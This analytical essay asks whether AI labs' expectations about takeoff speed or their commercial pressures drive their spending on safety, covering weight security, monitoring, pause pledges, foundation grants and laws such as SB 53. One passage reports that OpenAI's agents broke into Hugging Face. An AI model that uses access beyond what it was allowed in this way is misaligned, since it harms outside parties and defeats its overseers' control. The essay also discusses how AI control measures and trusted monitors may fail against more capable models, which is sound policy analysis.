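| Automated safety research | Moderate, since people could do much of the work themselves | Potentially very high, if people can check the results in time |
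| Securing model weights | High, if defenders use the head start | High, if the security is ready before the dangerous model |
| Being able to stop | Moderate, if preparation is cheap and false alarms are rare | High, if warnings come in time and rivals also stop |

Weight security has the strongest case for being worthwhile in both fast and slow takeoffs. Control, experiments on which kinds of alignment training carry over to new situations, and preparing to stop (as opposed to stopping) are also good investments in either case. So is resilience, although what it protects against depends on the speed of takeoff.

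People who disagree strongly about takeoff have endorsed many of the same safety measures. In 2025, Kokotajlo and two of his AI 2027 co-authors published a joint statement in Asterisk with Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. The statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, grew partly out of a workshop where some of the co-authors looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. All the co-authors support research on interpretability, scalable oversight, readable reasoning and how training generalizes. They also want controls that work even if alignment fails, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. Both sides think a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and want AI to spread through the economy, partly because defenders can use it.

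Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with AI 2027 about whether control can last. They expect control measures other than alignment to help manage AI's effects. AI 2027 agrees for weaker systems but expects those measures to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so it considers solving alignment essential. Forethought worries more about control failing in a fast takeoff, when new models would quickly become too capable for weaker, trusted models to monitor.

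The co-authors' agreement on policy is more useful than their agreement on forecasts. They all expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but AI has already solved a Millennium Prize problem. Audits and better-informed governments make sense whether or not that forecast was right. But the statement doesn't rank its proposals, so a lab could accept all of them and still spend almost nothing on the most urgent one.

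Some advice to governments also favours measures that work in many futures. CFG's *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe* selects twenty policies that perform well in all five of its scenarios, because betting heavily on one scenario could leave Europe unprepared for the others. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a RAND proposal that the United States keep its options open by spending money now on measures such as emergency plans and technology to verify possible agreements.

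In the worked example, though, a project that is fully useful in either takeoff is worth only 8% more than one that is useful only in a fast takeoff, because the slow case already has so many researchers. If today's work is only a tenth as useful in the fast case, the figure rises to 80%. So versatility is worth most to people who doubt they can aim their work accurately at a fast takeoff.

Some of the bets also depend on each other, which the formula doesn't account for. For example, an interpretability tool that raises an alarm does little good if the lab can't stop. A lab that is strong in two of Carlsmith's three requirements (safety progress, risk evaluation and restraint) may therefore gain more by improving the third than by improving the other two, even if another project scores higher on the formula.

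Even investments that help under both scenarios have different deadlines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) asks which problems people can leave for an aligned superintelligence to solve, and which they must deal with sooner because the problems arise too early or the opportunity to address them will pass. A lab might rebuild its monitors in a few months, but passing a law on DNA screening or replacing a hospital's old equipment can take years. If two investments look equally good, the one that takes longer to put in place should usually start first.

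## Whether scenarios drive safety spending

Choosing safety investments by takeoff scenario makes sense only if a lab settles on the scenario before deciding what to build. A lab might instead decide what it wants to build and sell, then adopt whichever scenario makes that plan look responsible.

Some decisions seem to have started from a scenario. OpenAI passed over mathematical research because self-improvement seemed more urgent, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up its most ambitious goal partly because AGI might be close. MIRI published the best case for the rival explanation, in a response to OpenAI's 2025 statement. The author thinks OpenAI often makes decisions that would be "dangerously misguided" by its own earlier views, so it needs to have changed its mind about something to justify them.

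If scenarios drive safety spending, a lab should reallocate money, computing power and staff soon after it changes its scenario, even when doing so costs it revenue. If labs instead pick scenarios to suit their plans, the plans should predate the scenarios, and labs should act more on a scenario's convenient implications than on its expensive ones.

### OpenAI's changes of mind

OpenAI had a commercial motive before it published its argument for continuous progress. In 2019, the year it held back GPT-2, it moved its operations into a for-profit subsidiary, and in 2020 it began selling access to GPT-3. The original nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. The research carried on in the subsidiary, so the drop isn't evidence of a cut in safety work. But the move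 does mean that OpenAI needed products to sell years before it called deployment a safety measure in its 2025 statement.

The argument wasn't new in 2025, however. In 2023, OpenAI wrote that a gradual transition to AGI was better than a sudden one, and that releasing weaker systems first would leave fewer situations with only one chance to get things right. It also said that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe and that AGI projects would probably need to slow down at critical moments. Neither of these claims helps to sell products. Brundage's account of GPT-2 suggests that some OpenAI staff were already thinking this way in 2019. So MIRI's author is probably wrong if he means that OpenAI invented the view to excuse its releases, though the need for revenue may well have helped the view prevail.

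The history of OpenAI's superalignment team fits less well with the idea that scenarios drive safety spending. In July 2023, the company said that superintelligence might arrive within the decade and that the company's current alignment methods would not work on it. It set up the team to solve the problem within four years, and pledged it a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI had already secured. Less than a year later, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and people familiar with its work told Fortune magazine that it never received the promised share. OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members elsewhere in the company.

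The investment disappeared even though OpenAI's main reason for it remained. In its 2025 statement, the company still expected AGI to start transforming the world within a few years.

The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of a fixed amount of computing power. Suppose a lab has 100 units of computing power, promises 20 to safety, and then triples its total every year. After three years it has 2,700 units, and the promised 20 are less than 1% of the total. A lab that expects its computing power to grow quickly should promise a share of future computing power if it wants safety research to keep up.

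OpenAI's research did change along with its scenario in 2026. In *Hello World*, which introduces its alignment research blog, OpenAI says it studies how to develop AI safely, "in particular" AI capable of recursive self-improvement. OpenAI also had evidence for the new scenario. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in mid-August, although people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. But the previous autumn, OpenAI had set a goal of building an automated researcher, so much of this evidence came from the project that the scenario supports.

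OpenAI's spending on monitoring and containment followed a different timetable. The company was already predicting in June that AI would soon set the pace of AI research, but it rebuilt its monitoring only after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The break-in explains the timing of this expensive change much better than the scenario does. OpenAI said in August that it was moving resources to safety, but outsiders can't tell how many staff moved.

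### What the foundation pays for

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, may be a clearer example of a change in views leading to a change in spending. Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the foundation's resilience programme, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that OpenAI's early team thought making AI benefit society depended mainly on solving alignment. The foundation now considers alignment only one part of the problem, and Zaremba wrote that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants.

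The foundation's grants grew from $7.6 million in 2024 to about $41 million in 2025. In eight months of 2026 it approved $1 billion and paid out hundreds of millions, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). But its wealth also grew. It started 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with a stake in OpenAI worth about $167 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The foundation could not have funded $1 billion in grants from $14 million, whatever takeoff scenario it expected, so the restructuring accounts for most of the growth.

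A scenario could have more influence on how the foundation divides its money. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) describes a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience, without dividing it between the two. The foundation announced $100 million for its first life sciences grants in April, and *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for health data in September. Together, these are well above the $130 million that Zaremba reported for resilience, though the resilience total may have grown since. Part of the resilience money also funds research on how AI affects young people, which is reasonable but does little to prepare anyone for a fast takeoff.

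OpenAI has directly funded outside alignment research at least once, with a contribution that *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* (Particle.news) puts at $7.5 million. The Alignment Project, led by Britain's AI Security Institute, chose 60 research projects in its first round, and OpenAI said it would have no influence on the choice. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) cites reported accounts that put OpenAI's 2025 costs at $34 billion, which would make the contribution equal to about two hours of spending. OpenAI surely spends far more on safety internally, but it doesn't publish a total.

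### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both expected continuous progress, but they prioritized different safety work. OpenAI relied most on learning from releases and reading its models' reasoning. Google DeepMind's plan drew on many methods and gave deployment a smaller role.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes other differences. Seven experts graded nine AI companies for it, using evidence up to 3 June. OpenAI led in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a wider range of outside testers. Google DeepMind had strong watermarking, which marks AI-generated content so that people can identify it. It had also extended its safety framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company.

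Differences between the scenarios could explain some of the gap. Google DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity allows for very fast progress, which is a reason to prepare methods in advance. But that doesn't explain the watermarking or why OpenAI chose chain-of-thought monitoring as its main way of checking models.

The labs' research histories explain more. Pachocki writes that OpenAI understood the potential of chain-of-thought monitoring while it was developing reasoning models, so the people who knew most about the method already worked there. Google DeepMind likewise had Neel Nanda, an expert in interpretability. Researchers tend to keep working on what they are good at, and it makes sense for a lab to let them, because experts get more done with the same money. A lab's safety portfolio may therefore reflect its hiring from years ago as much as the takeoff it expects.

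Neither company publishes how it divides its safety budget among these methods, so outsiders often count papers instead. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It found few or none on several topics that the companies had little incentive to pursue, such as the safety of many AI systems interacting, which is mild evidence that incentives affect the choice of topics. But the count ends two years before the changes of 2026, and papers are a poor measure of spending because a paper may take a weekend or a year of work, and labs have good reasons to keep some security research secret.

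### Different scenarios, same purchases

People with very different takeoff scenarios support monitoring and cyber defence. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread over decades, want AI tools for defenders. Anthropic, which thinks AI may soon build its own successors, gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview. On 3 September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to helping the people who protect essential services.

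Even if scenarios drive safety spending, labs that expect different takeoffs could make similar investments. Monitoring and cyber defence are useful in both slow and fast takeoffs, so labs that planned carefully would fund them whatever they expected. But labs would also make similar investments if they were all responding to the same customers, incidents and critics.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) points out that OpenAI made its commitment while facing more scrutiny over the Hugging Face break-in. The US$1 billion includes subsidized access to OpenAI's cyber models, along with training, technical support and partnerships. Subsidized access can win future customers, and it may cost a company much less than its price suggests. If a $1 billion programme included $600 million of access valued at full price, and that access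 cost $200 million to provide, the programme would cost $600 million in total. A hospital that finds its security holes through the programme still benefits, whatever OpenAI's motives.

A simpler explanation is that models got better at hacking. Cyber defence was missing from the resilience priorities Taylor listed in March, but Zaremba later made it one of four. The foundation could have recognised that hospitals needed help without changing its view of takeoff.

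Monitoring has a similar advantage for labs because they can fund it without stopping their work. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained that "detection is not prevention" and judged the industry's existential safety efforts, including Google DeepMind's monitoring commitments, entirely inadequate. They gave no company more than a C− in that area.

### The price of stopping

The ability to pause development is a better test, because it is more valuable if takeoff is fast, but using it costs a lab revenue. By June, the reviewers found, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as voluntary safety measures eroding before governments have replaced them with anything durable.

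The companies' retreat from their pledges to pause is the strongest evidence that competition influences safety decisions more than takeoff scenarios do. Anthropic and OpenAI were coming to expect self-improvement within a few years, which should have made them more willing to promise a pause. Some companies argued that pausing alone achieves little if rivals continue. That may be true, but they also had rivals when they made the pledges, so they probably retreated because they now had more to lose.

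In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's stock market filing that its core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals without this. He counts roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power, against $131 billion on hand. The company was profitable in the first half of the year, but a long halt to development would leave it paying for chips while its income suffered. Such contracts make sense only if demand keeps growing quickly, so a lab that has signed them has a strong financial reason to keep believing in a scenario where it does.

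Anthropic has some legal protection against pressure from investors. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated public purpose, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This gives its directors room to spend on safety at the expense of profit, but doesn't require them to spend any particular amount. R&D World puts the company's research and development spending at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026, a total that doesn't separate safety from capabilities.

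Labs sometimes do more than they have pledged. After the reviewers stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI paused training and held back a model, and Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators. Commercial motives alone don't easily explain these decisions, though both companies also had reputations to protect. OpenAI's pauses lasted weeks and mostly followed incidents. This evidence suggests that a lab's takeoff scenario has a good deal of influence on what its researchers study, but much less on how much revenue the lab will give up.

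### What the law pays for

Legal duties also explain some of the convergence. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires similar frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report. A company needs some monitoring to report incidents reliably, whether it expects a takeoff in two years or never. These duties create little demand for interpretability or better alignment training.

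The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Yet its reviewers saw no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. A framework is therefore weak evidence that a company has thought hard about takeoff, or even that it has hired people to do so.

But law can't explain everything either. The French company Mistral came last in the index, even though the European Union is a leader in AI safety regulation. The reviewers said Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI. The company may spend little on safety because its leaders don't expect dangerous AI, which would be a clear case of a scenario driving spending. Or its leaders may play down the danger because a smaller company can't easily afford to prepare for it.

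### Meta's missing scenario

Meta is a useful comparison because its takeoff scenario is hard to identify. For years it gave away the weights of its Llama models, which makes most sense if AI is a normal technology or if dangerous models are a long way off. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta had seen glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves and that superintelligence was in sight. At the time, Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, was arguing that large language models would never lead to human-level AI.

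Meta still adopted many of the same policies as labs with clearer views. It rose from sixth place to fourth in the 2026 index after publishing a more detailed framework, which includes provisions on losing control of AI. It pays outsiders who find flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. It also weakened its pledge to pause, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did. If a company can adopt these policies without a consistent scenario, they are weak evidence of what other labs expect.

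Similar policies don't prove that scenarios are irrelevant, because Meta could have copied measures that other labs first adopted for good reasons. It could also be investing a very different amount than those labs in carrying out the policies. The reviewers noticed one gap between Meta's policy and its practice. Its whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the company was enforcing an agreement that stopped a person from criticizing it.

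Labs could make it much easier to tell whether scenarios drive safety spending by publishing, every few months, the share of their staff and computing power that goes to each area of safety work. Changes in those shares after a lab revised its forecasts would suggest that scenarios influence spending. If the shares changed only after break-ins, new laws or rivals' launches, the scenarios would look more like explanations written afterwards.
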